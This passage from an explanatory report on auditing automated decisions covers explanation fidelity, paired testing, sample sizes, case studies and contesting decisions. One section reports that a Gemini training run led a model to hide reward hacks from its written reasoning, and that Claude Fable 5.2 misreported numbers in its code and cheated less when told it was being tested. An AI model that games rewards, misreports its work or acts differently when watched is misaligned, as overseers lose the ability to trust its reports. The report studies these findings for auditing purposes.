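Here *f* is the model, *g* is the simpler model that serves as the explanation, and the average covers altered applications *z* that resemble the applicant's. This measure is called "local faithfulness", but it measures error, so 0 is a perfect match and larger numbers are worse.

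Suppose the lender sends a simplified version of its rule without the debt ratio:

Simplified score = 8 + income + 3 × years at address − 15 × missed payments

For this applicant, the simplified formula gives a score of 29, the same as the real rule. The reviewer then tries four changes, one at a time. Both formulas return 34 with an income of 35, 35 with four years at the address, and 44 with no missed payment. With a debt ratio of 32, the real rule returns 39 but the simplified one still returns 29. The squared errors are 0, 0, 0 and 100, so their average is 25.

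If the lender returns only yes-or-no answers, the reviewer can calculate how often the explanation's decision on the altered applications matches the lender's. Here the share is 100 per cent, because 39 and 29 are both refusals. Another test with a debt ratio of 31 would expose the omission. If the reviewer never changed the debt ratio, both measures would be perfect. A fidelity figure therefore means little without a description of the test applications, which should include changes to factors the explanation omits.

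An explanation given as a rule needs a slightly different measure. The lender might write that it refuses people who have a missed payment and a debt ratio above 40. Such rules are called anchors, and an anchor's "precision" is the share of similar applications meeting its conditions that get the same decision. This applicant would meet both conditions with an income of 41 but would be approved, so the precision is below 100 per cent if the test includes such incomes.

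### Repeating the explanation

Some methods use random numbers, so a second run may produce different reasons. LIME draws a new set of altered applications each time unless the user fixes the random settings. A simple way to measure instability is to run the explanation R times and average the distance between every pair of results:

Instability = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ |Eᵣ(x) − Eₛ(x)|, summed over all pairs of runs r < s

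Eᵣ(x) is the list of attributions from run *r*, and the distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose an explanation method is run three times on a complicated model. Debt and the missed payment each get −12 points in the first and third runs, but −9 and −15 in the second, while the other attributions stay the same. The distances between pairs of runs are 6, 0 and 6, so the instability is their average, 4 points. The two factors tie for the main reason in the first and third runs, but the missed payment is the main reason in the second.

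TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, can avoid the problem. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* reports no variation across ten runs of TreeSHAP on the same input. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP more stable than LIME on synthetic data. But a stable explanation can still be unsuitable. For example, SHAP will attribute −10 to the applicant's income every time if the lender keeps using the average applicant as the baseline.

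Repeated runs can use many queries. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SHAP needs 500 extra queries by default to explain one prediction and LIME needs 5,000. The 20,000 queries in the invented audit agreement would cover 40 SHAP explanations or four LIME explanations. The reviewer could supply the random settings and ask the lender to do the repeated runs. The reviewer should choose several settings, because a single fixed one would make the explanation reproducible but hide how much it varies.

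### Trying another method

Different methods often produce different explanations of the same model. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit risk model. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse) was 0.43, which could easily have arisen by chance. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

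These rankings come from a single study and describe the model as a whole. Still, order matters a great deal when a lender gives only a few principal reasons. In this model the top five features accounted for 67.4 per cent of SHAP's total attribution, so even five reasons would leave out about a third of it.

*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between methods as evidence and disagreement as a reason for caution. In its credit example, the methods all identified loan duration, loan size, low savings and the lack of a checking account as important. Their results for age were less consistent. TreeSHAP and LIME both showed that youth raised the model's output and that several older age bands lowered it. KernelSHAP, another way to estimate SHAP values, gave a similar result for the youngest people but showed almost no effect for other ages.

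Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods use the same baseline, fill in missing inputs the same way, and alter the applications the same way, because otherwise they calculate different quantities. It cites earlier work in which the median rank correlation between common methods was below 0.5, and a proof that no attribution method can have every property users might reasonably want.

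How to fill in missing inputs is the least obvious of these choices. One approach replaces a missing input with its baseline value and ignores how it relates to the other inputs. Another uses a value typical of people who share the known inputs. If people who move often also tend to miss payments, the second approach can attribute some of the effect of a missed payment to years at an address.

Two explanation methods can disagree about whether a feature raised or lowered a model's output. In an example from Rawal and colleagues, a model gave a 30-year-old a 23.5 per cent probability of diabetes. According to SHAP, the person's age raised that probability, but according to the researchers' own method, Rule of Thumb, it lowered it. SHAP estimates how the output changes when age moves from its average to 30, whereas Rule of Thumb estimates how much a guess about the output should change once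 you learn that someone is 30. Both calculations can be correct even when their results have opposite signs.

A reviewer comparing explanation methods should first match their settings, then report any disagreement that remains. To check one stated reason, it is usually better to change that input and rerun the model.

Agreement with people is even weaker evidence that an explanation matches the model. Rawal and colleagues also explained a language model's predictions about court appeals and compared the explanations with passages that human annotators had marked as important. Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74 and LIME 0.62, while random highlighting scored 0.47. These scores measure how closely an explanation resembles a person's reading of the case, but the model might have relied on something no lawyer would have marked.

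### Comparing similar cases

Similar applicants should normally receive similar scores and similar explanations. Popoola and Sheppard give a standard formula for the first half of this, which a reviewer can adapt to explanations:

|E(x) − E(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

The left side is the distance between two applicants' explanations, and d(x, x′) is the distance between their details. L is the largest ratio of the first distance to the second that the reviewer will accept. To calculate d, someone first has to decide how a year at an address compares with a missed payment.

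If a second applicant has the same details as the first but a debt ratio of 41, the attribution for debt should change from −12 to −11 and the others should stay the same. If the second letter gives income as the main reason, the reviewer should ask whether the lender changed the baseline, the method or the model between the two letters. A sudden change can also be legitimate. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical applicants, one aged 17 and the other 18, where only the 18-year-old is old enough to take out a loan.

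Two people can receive the same decision for different reasons. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two approved applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as race. The model penalises one more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income, a difference that comparing approvals would not reveal. Popoola and Sheppard also cite research that found explanations were less accurate for members of minorities, so the reviewer should calculate fidelity separately for each group.

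They go further and argue that explanations made after a decision can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because causes cannot be determined from the data alone. They support this with a proof sketch and earlier results. The argument is a good reason not to accept innocent-looking attributions as clearance, but suspicious ones are still worth attention because a reviewer can use them to choose which inputs to change next.

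### What an accurate attribution cannot establish

An explanation can pass all five tests without proving that the lender should have approved the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues studied cases where LIME conflicts with common sense, such as when it shows that a higher income lowers the estimated chance of repayment. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this conflict establishes an error in the model only if LIME's fit is good enough that its average squared error is smaller than the variance of the effect it assigns to income.

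Suppose LIME estimates that each extra €1,000 of income lowers the probability of repayment by half a percentage point, and the incomes in the altered applications have a variance of 16. The threshold is 0.5² × 16, or 4. If the average squared error is 3, the model must be wrong about someone with details like the applicant's, though not necessarily about the applicant herself. If the average squared error is 9, the strange result may come from LIME's poor fit. Freiesleben and colleagues reach similar conclusions about counterfactuals and anchors.

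They did not analyse SHAP in the same detail, but they doubt that a related method combining SHAP with counterfactuals can reliably detect even nearby errors, because it depends on predictions for people very unlike the applicant. The average applicant in the worked example, who scores 72, illustrates this problem.

Huang and Grote offer a partial reply. They distinguish evidence that justifies a review from the stronger evidence needed to reverse a decision, and they think the right counterfactual can justify a review. If an employer would have interviewed someone of another race with the same qualifications, the rejected person has grounds to demand a review, even if race was not the main reason for the rejection. Their argument is a good objection to relying on a ranked list of factors. An applicant might score 39 after losing 15 points for a missed payment and 2 for a characteristic that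 the lender may not use. The 2 points would rank near the bottom of her list of reasons, but she would have scored 41 without that deduction.

A counterfactual is often only the first step in contesting a decision. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was rejected after taking personality tests. The counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview would not be enough to show discrimination. He would also need evidence that his disorder had lowered his result and that the disorder was not relevant to the work.

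The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can be a starting point for a challenge, and they deliberately set discrimination aside. Their argument is strongest when an applicant claims that the model misjudged her chance of repaying, while Huang and Grote's is strongest when the law forbids the lender from using a particular factor.

Górski wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification. He compares a bank that relies on a score to a judge who relies on an expert's report. The judge must still give reasons for the ruling, though nobody expects a description of the judge's neurons firing, and Górski thinks the bank should also give reasons for its decision. He also points to studies in which lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of LIME, SHAP and similar tools.

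Reviewers need technical explanations even when applicants have little use for them. If a lender writes that it deducted 15 points because people who miss payments default more often, the number may not help the applicant, but a reviewer can use it to check the deduction by changing one input. Checking the reason for the deduction requires repayment records, and deciding whether the lender may act on that reason requires a lawyer. A legal justification does not prove what the model did, since a lender could write a plausible one for a decision it reached on other grounds.

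### Written reasoning from language models

The tests with planted hints showed that a language model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In October 2026, Google published evidence that training can make such omissions more common.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which Google looked for "reward hacks", shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task properly. According to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a penalty for these shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

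According to passages of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which 11 went unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, of which 46 went unmentioned. Someone who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the model had improved.

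In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The percentages come from one small run on training tasks, so they do not show how often a deployed chatbot leaves out its real reason for refusing a loan. They do show that when a model doesn't mention a factor, this is only weak evidence that the factor played no part. A reviewer should ask the model's provider whether training ever rewarded or penalised the text of the model's reasoning, because a lender that only uses the model may not know.

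More recent but very tentative evidence concerns how models describe their finished work. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offered a chance to cheat. An automated grader had marked some solutions as cheating, but the model's descriptions were so convincing that peralice at first suspected false alarms. Only a closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its code, and that the differences materially changed what the solutions did.

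The same post reports that adding one sentence telling the model it was taking part in a benchmark cut its cheating rate on one task from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. A reviewer's test applications should therefore look like ordinary ones, or the model may behave better during the review than it does with real applicants.

The most direct way to check the explanations of a chatbot that recommends whether to approve loans is to change one detail of an application and compare the recommendations and stated reasons. Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, the reviewer should submit each version many times. Suppose it recommends approval in 40 out of 50 runs with one postcode and in 25 out of 50 with another, and never mentions the postcode. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap, so the postcode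 probably influenced the recommendation and the stated reasons were incomplete.

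## Testing decisions from outside

The checks so far all start from an explanation. If the lender gives none, or the reviewer distrusts it, the reviewer can still use the decisions as evidence. They can submit matched applications, repeat them over time, collect records from past applicants or, if a public body runs the system, request that body's files. None of this requires access to the model's internals. For comparing groups, experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that extra queries help more than deeper access.

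### Paired applications

A paired test uses two applications that differ in one respect. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the method to labour-market studies, most famously one from 2004 by Bertrand and Mullainathan. They answered real job advertisements with fictitious applications under distinctively white or Black names and compared how many got a callback. Everything relevant to the job was the same, so a consistent difference had to come from the name or what it suggested to the employer.

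If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, a single pair of applications that differ in one detail can prove that the detail mattered. If the lender approves an application but refuses it after the reviewer changes only the district, the district changed that decision. One pair can't show how often this happens. Fictitious loan applications are legally risky, so the method is safest where the lender or a regulator has agreed to the test.

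The reviewer should choose borderline applications. Suppose the invented lender secretly deducted 5 points from everyone in one district. The applicant who scored 29 would score 24 there, and the lender would refuse her either way, but someone with 42 points would drop to 37 and lose the loan. A reviewer who saw only decisions and tested only weak applications would miss the deduction.

Studies disagree about bias in language models that screen résumés. *Counterfactual Bias Testing* cites 2024 research in which names that signalled race, ethnicity or gender shifted the models' hiring decisions. Rawal and colleagues repeated a different study and found that race, gender and political orientation had a negligible effect on GPT-4.1-nano. But that model had to pick out IT workers from a pool that included chefs, teachers and construction workers. Probably few candidates were borderline, which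 may explain part of the disagreement.

Names are also an imprecise signal. They can suggest age or social class as well as race, and a system may infer race from a school or club that the reviewer left unchanged. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, neutralises every detail that might stand in for a protected characteristic, then scores each real application again. In a test on a standard dataset, reviewing 5 per cent of decisions this way found 55 per cent of the people harmed, compared with 6 per cent when reviewers selected cases by group. But someone has to decide which details count as stand-ins, and an outsider needs a way to rescore real applications.

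### Repeated queries

A reviewer who resubmits the same applications every week can find out whether the system gives random answers and whether it has changed. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. If the answers to these applications shift partway through a study, the reviewer should analyse the periods before and after the shift separately.

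Repeated tests can also reveal the reviewer to the company. A Reuters investigation based on internal documents (Carrier Management, 2025) described how Meta responded when Japanese regulators searched its public ad library for scams. Meta staff identified the search terms and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find the scams, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. According to one memo, staff found fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none on the last four days.

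Meta replied that this was not misleading, because it had removed the scams from its platforms as well as from the library. It had removed them, but this made the regulators' searches a poor measure of how many scams ordinary users still saw.

A company that recognises test queries could also answer them falsely to hide a gap in approval rates between two groups. In a test with 200 queries per group, each false answer changes a group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so just two can hide one percentage point of the gap.

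The reviewer can defend against this by including cases whose true answers they already know, for example from real applicants' decision letters. Suppose 20 of the 400 queries are such cases and the company cannot tell which. If it falsifies two answers, the reviewer has about a 10 per cent chance of catching it. To hide a 10-point gap, it would have to falsify at least 20, which raises the chance to 64 per cent. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* proposes a stronger defence, in which the company must answer a much larger set of queries and cryptography hides which ones the auditor will count. Only someone who can impose the procedure, such as a regulator, can use it against an unwilling company.

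### How many cases are enough

Paired tests cannot find every disparity. The invented rule has no input for district, so two applications that differ only in district always get the same score. But it awards 3 points for each year at an address. If many people in one district moved there recently, the lender will refuse applicants from that district more often. The reviewer will see this only by comparing real applicants across districts.

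Suppose the lender approved 60 per cent of a random sample of applicants from one district and 50 per cent from another. The margin of error on the gap is

Margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The factor 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin, which means that if the reviewer repeated the study many times, about 95 per cent of the resulting ranges would contain the true gap.

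With 100 applicants from each district, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24/100 + 0.25/100) = 0.137, or about 14 percentage points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 24 points, so the lender may approve applicants from both districts at the same rate, or slightly favour the second. With 750 from each, the margin falls to 5 points and the range narrows to between 5 and 15 points.

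Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. A reviewer who only wants to detect a 10-point gap needs fewer than 750 cases per group, but more than the 190 or so that give a margin of 10 points. With 190, if the true gap is 10 points, roughly half of all samples will show a smaller gap, too small to rule out chance. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, the reviewer needs about 385 per group.

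The margin depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If 1,400 of the 1,500 applicants come from one district and 100 from the other, the margin is 10 points instead of 5. The reviewer should also decide which districts to compare before looking at the results. At this 95 per cent standard, 20 comparisons will produce, on average, one "significant" gap even if the lender treats every district identically.

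Paired tests need fewer cases because the two applications in each pair differ only in the trait being tested. Suppose a reviewer submits 100 pairs that differ only in district to a system with some randomness. In 10 pairs only one application succeeds, and each time it is the one from the first district. If district made no difference, all 10 would favor the same district in about one study in 500.

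None of these calculations can correct for a biased sample. If people who were refused are more eager to share their letters, collecting 7,500 letters instead of 750 will make the estimate more precise but no less biased.

### What a gap leaves open

Even a precisely measured gap can have several causes. Suppose the lender approves 70 per cent of people with clean payment records and 20 per cent of people with a missed payment, whichever district they live in. In the first district, 80 per cent of applicants have clean records. In the second, 60 per cent do. The approval rates are then

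First district: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

Second district: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%

The whole 10-point gap comes from missed payments. The lender could still be at fault if it makes more errors recording payments in the second district, or if the 15-point deduction is larger than its repayment data justify. But the reviewer now knows to check payment records rather than look for a hidden penalty on postcodes.

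The gap is not necessarily unlawful. District is not usually a protected characteristic, although it may correlate closely with ethnicity. Under EU discrimination law, a company can defend a rule that disadvantages a protected group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the US four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from employment law that treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's as a warning sign. Here the ratio is 50/60, or 83 per cent, so the gap would not trigger the warning.

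### Donated and scraped records

A reviewer who cannot submit applications can collect results that the system has already produced. For *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its Brands in Search Results* (2021), journalists at The Markup, a US news organisation, ran 3,492 popular product searches on Amazon and analysed the first page of results for each. They did not log in, so personal histories did not affect the results, but logged-in customers might have seen different ones.

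Donated records fill that gap. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded their searches. Amazon's own brands ranked above products with similar observable features, and their advantage was 30 to 60 per cent of the one sponsored products get. Volunteers may shop differently from other customers, and the similar products may differ in ways the extension did not record. But the two studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the result considerably stronger.

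Reviewers who can't get a company's full data should at least draw the sample of records themselves. According to *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), a company can pick a sample that looks representative and passes a fairness test even though its full data fail the test. Statistical checks catch some of these samples but not all, and the paper recommends larger samples as the most effective protection.

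### Five imitations of Amazon's ranking

Because they cannot query the original model, reviewers often train a surrogate on scraped records and explain that instead. In August 2026, Rawal and colleagues tested this practice on The Markup's data. Each case paired the first two results of an Amazon search, and the surrogate had to predict which product Amazon had put first. Its inputs included differences in star ratings and whether Amazon owned the brand, sold the product or shipped it.

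The researchers trained two random forests (collections of decision trees) and three logistic regressions as surrogates. One forest used The Markup's settings and the other used a software package's defaults. All five surrogates were about equally accurate (69 to 72 per cent of pairs predicted correctly), but their SHAP explanations differed. The number of reviews was the second most important factor in The Markup's version, but other surrogates ranked the factors below the top one differently. Amazon could therefore have disputed any claim about reviews by training another model.

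However, all five ranked Amazon's ownership of the brand first, which supports The Markup's main finding. In *Amazon Puts Its Own Brands First Above Better Rated Products* (2021), The Markup reported that Amazon's ownership alone could predict the top spot in seven out of ten cases. The full surrogates did hardly any better, so the other inputs apparently added little to the predictions. That may be why equally accurate models could use those inputs so differently.

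Rawal and colleagues used the experiment to promote their own method, Rule of Thumb, which works directly on the recorded results. It also ranked brand ownership first, but it found that products sold by Amazon itself had an advantage that the surrogates had not revealed. They argue that this result does not depend on the choice of surrogate. That claim is slightly too strong, because Rule of Thumb also fits a model to the records, adding up a separate contribution from each factor. The method also identifies what predicts a ranking, which may not be what causes it. A reviewer who has only scraped data should train several different models and report only the findings they share.

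### A language model as auditor

A reviewer who can query the system can test cases of their own choosing, not only those in the records. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well an AI auditor could do this. They trained eight models on data from a stroke trial to predict death or disability from 25 details recorded when patients joined the trial. They made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy. Some flaws made the model underestimate the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some added an abrupt jump in risk, for example at a certain age.

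The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, examined each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had planted flaws. It could only submit invented patients and read the predicted risk. The researchers had decided in advance how to judge its answers, and a program applied those rules.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96 per cent). All three misses involved the same model, which had the weakest of the reversed risk factors. GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model, and these reproduced an average of 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' outputs. For two neural networks, access to the weights barely improved the surrogates compared with queries alone. But the typical surrogate had 128 terms, far too many for a doctor or patient to take in.

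False alarms were a bigger problem. The program could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60 per cent of those failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but small, typically a jump that would change a 20 per cent risk to about 22 per cent. For 15 per cent of the checkable reports, the program found nothing in the model that matched the description. The auditor listed more problems for the models without planted flaws than for those with them, so a long list doesn't indicate a bad model.

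Liu and Yang wrote an ordinary script that found all 24 planted flaws. The script had an advantage because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. But the instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds, and most of the flaws were large. For example, an underestimate of the size they planted would turn a 20 per cent risk into about 8 per cent. The study therefore doesn't show how well a language model finds small flaws, or flaws it hasn't been told to look for.

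A reviewer of the invented lender could use a language model to suggest suspicious patterns, then test each one with new queries before reporting it. In Liu and Yang's study, the planted flaw was listed first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, so it makes sense to start at the top of the list.

### Public records and Sweden's welfare model

Public-records laws can produce much better evidence than outside testing, but they mostly cover public bodies, and the results vary widely. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, has used them to investigate systems that look for welfare fraud. For its Rotterdam investigation (2023), it had the city's algorithm and built a public interface showing how the algorithm calculated a risk score. Amsterdam was also forthcoming, and Lighthouse Reports spent eight months testing that city's model and analysing outcomes for people the model had flagged.

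Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused almost everything that reporters requested. According to Lighthouse Reports (2024), the reporters sent their first request in October 2021 and dozens more over three years. The agency said that disclosure would help fraudsters. As a test, the reporters asked for figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it called those confidential too.

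*How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes data on a model that a Swedish benefits agency used to score parents who claimed an allowance for staying at home with a sick child. High scores led to an investigation. The data came from an independent body that supervises the agency, rather than the agency itself. That body had criticised the model in 2018 and released the data behind its report. The data covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

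The random cases let the reporters estimate how often people in each group made mistakes and compare that with the model's choices. If an agency investigates only the people its model flags, nobody learns how often everyone else makes mistakes. The table gives each group's rate as a multiple of the comparison group's.

| Group and comparison | Selected by the model | Flagged despite no mistake | Flagged people who had made a mistake |
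|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree and degree | 3.31 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 2.97 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

The evidence is strongest for women. In the random sample they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often, and its selections of women were slightly less accurate. For the other groups, the measures conflict, as they did in the COMPAS dispute. People with a foreign background who had made no mistake were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated, but investigators also found mistakes more often among the people in this group whom the model flagged.

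The agency had since designed its own fairness test. A group fails the first step if its share of the flagged people is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse Reports calculated that these limits would let the model select nearly four times as many women as men. When the reporters applied the test, only the result for higher education failed the first step, and it passed the second, so the agency would not have had to change anything.

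The reporters could not tell from the data why the model behaved this way, because the agency withheld the model's code and list of inputs. They also received a separate file for each characteristic and could not combine them, so they could not check whether women with foreign backgrounds fared worst. The agency did not dispute the analysis. It argued that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. However, an investigation could delay parents' payments.

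Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened a case in June 2025, and its letter to the agency cited the Lighthouse Reports article. The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped in order to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it now received data on absences from employers. IMY closed the case on 18 November 2025 because the processing it had meant to examine had ended, and it did not rule on whether the model had been lawful.

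## Contesting a decision about one person

Suppose the refused applicant finds that the lender's records list a payment as missed when she made it on time. This is the easiest kind of case to win, because the lender should have approved her under its own rule. If the records are right but she thinks the rule is unfair, she needs different evidence, and probably someone with the power to change the rule.

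### When the data are wrong

Her first step is to keep a copy of the application she sent, the refusal, and a bank statement that shows when she made the disputed payment. She should also ask the lender in writing to keep her recorded details and the version of the rule it used, since a later version might score her differently.

She then compares every recorded detail with her own documents. Freiesleben and colleagues give examples of errors she would not otherwise see, such as a duplicate entry in a credit history or a court record that belongs to someone with the same name. Some errors do not change the outcome. If the lender recorded her debt ratio as 42 per cent when it was 40, correcting that alone would raise her score to 31, still below the pass mark.

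Next, she asks the lender to rerun the same version of the rule with the corrected data. The result is 44, so the lender could refuse her only by questioning its own rule. She should request a new decision as well as a corrected record, and ask the lender to notify any credit bureau whose records contain the same error. Otherwise, the next lender may refuse her for the same reason.

If the lender won't rerun the rule, she can ask for a human review, then use the lender's appeal procedure, and finally go to a regulator or a court. She should make the same claim with the same evidence each time, so that later reviewers can see what the lender knew and when. An internal appeal may not extend the deadline for a lawsuit, so she should check that date before waiting for an answer.

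### When the data are right

Now suppose she did miss the payment, and objects instead to the 3 points the rule awards for each year at an address. She has lived at hers for only two years because she moved for work. A rerun would not help her, and winning the argument might not get her the loan either. If the lender gave everyone the 15 points that its average applicant earns for length of residence, she would score 38.

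Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people need to know a system's purpose and rationale, as well as its mechanics, to decide whether to contest its decisions. Suppose a lender scores a loan applicant partly on her years at an address. The mechanics are simple, but she doesn't know why the lender counts those years, and she lacks the repayment data that would show whether people who move often default more. She may need a regulator or a court order to get those data.

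She can also submit evidence the rule doesn't use, such as ten years of rent paid on time at several addresses. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "overruling evidence". They prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the lender has the best possible model for whatever evidence it uses. No real lender has such a model for a folder of rent receipts, so a person has to judge how much the receipts should count. Applicants will also tend to submit only evidence that favours them, which the proof does not cover. Overruling evidence is therefore a good reason to review the decision, but the lender may still reasonably uphold it.

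Disagreement between equally accurate models is another kind of evidence. A developer makes some arbitrary choices when training a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about one person. Suppose the lender trained 100 such models, and 70 would refuse her while 30 would approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. She still doesn't know which models are wrong, and most of the 100 would refuse her.

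Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this disagreement to applicants, although they acknowledge that training many models could be expensive. They say the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to this information and a chance to test alternative inputs. That is more than the EU's Court of Justice required in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

### What makes human review real

A reviewer who only confirms that 29 is less than 40 adds nothing. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, calls this kind of formal sign-off "ceremonial" and contrasts it with a "substantive" review, which examines the evidence and reasoning. It notes repeated warnings that reviews become ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the system's output reads fluently.

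Experimental evidence suggests that people defer to scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Green and Chen, who asked participants to decide pretrial cases with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened their racial disparity, because participants anchored on the number. A sensible precaution is to have the reviewer read the applicant's file and form a view before seeing the score.

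*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists things an outsider can check: how often reviewers reject or correct the system's output and why, how long they spend on each case, what training they have, and whether they are free to approve. It also recommends that a different person handle the appeal. A high correction rate does not prove the reviews are good, so someone also has to read individual cases. Time per case is a simpler test, because an employee who reviews 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, hardly enough to read a bank statement.

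A low number of appeals is not reassuring either, because people may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences of complaining.

*Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals from an e-commerce company's records. Reviewers overturned 19 of the original decisions, taking an average of 4.9 investigative steps in those cases, more than in the others. This fits the idea that finding an error takes work, but the sample is small, and reviewers may document their work more carefully when they overrule a colleague.

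Better information might help reviewers too. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested this with 48 people who made parole decisions, and reports that fairness explanations made the decisions fairer. However, the explanations came from a random number generator, so the study shows how people respond to warnings of bias, not whether a real system could supply accurate ones.

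Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations in the UK, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the justice system affected the people whose cases went through them.

### Five ways a challenge can fail

Stewart divides the obstacles to a challenge into five types. The middle column applies them to the invented lender.

| Failure | What happens to the applicant | Proposed remedy |
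|---|---|---|
| No reason | The lender says only that it refused her | A duty to explain |
| A reason without evidence | It cites a missed payment but won't let her check or test anything | A right to evidence |
| Evidence without a forum | She has a bank statement, but nobody will consider it | A compulsory appeal route |
| A forum without standards | A reviewer reads the statement but has no criteria for reversing the decision | Published standards and precedents |
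| Standards without a remedy | The lender admits the error but does not correct it | A duty to put things right |

An American applicant can win a dispute over her credit file and still have the lender decline to reopen her application. A challenge to the rule that awards points for years at an address is likely to fail for lack of standards, since even a sympathetic reviewer may have no basis for deciding how many points each year should be worth.

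Stewart identified lack of evidence as the main obstacle in 126 of 168 legal disputes. It may not be the most common obstacle in general, because people who never receive a reason may never bring a case.

### Loomis and the Houston teachers

Two American cases show how much depends on what the challenger can check and how heavily the organisation relies on the score.

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. A report prepared for his sentencing included an assessment by COMPAS, the tool in the ProPublica dispute. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

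Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of his COMPAS score because the developer kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He could check the report's 21 questions and answers about him, such as how many times the police had arrested him, but not how COMPAS weighted them. The judges could not check the weighting either, since the developer had not disclosed its method to the court or the defendant, as the *Harvard Law Review* comment *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017) points out.

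The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating them as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Any report that includes the scores must warn in writing, among other things, that the weights are secret and that some studies suggest the tool may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.

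Loomis lost largely because the sentencing judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Such a statement is hard to test, and at sentencing the judge had told Loomis that the COMPAS assessment identified him as a high risk to the community.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in a separate opinion agreeing with the result, called the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". She thought the court had been wrong to refuse a brief from the tool's developer. Stewart wrongly attributes the phrase to the court and takes it to refer to COMPAS's opacity.

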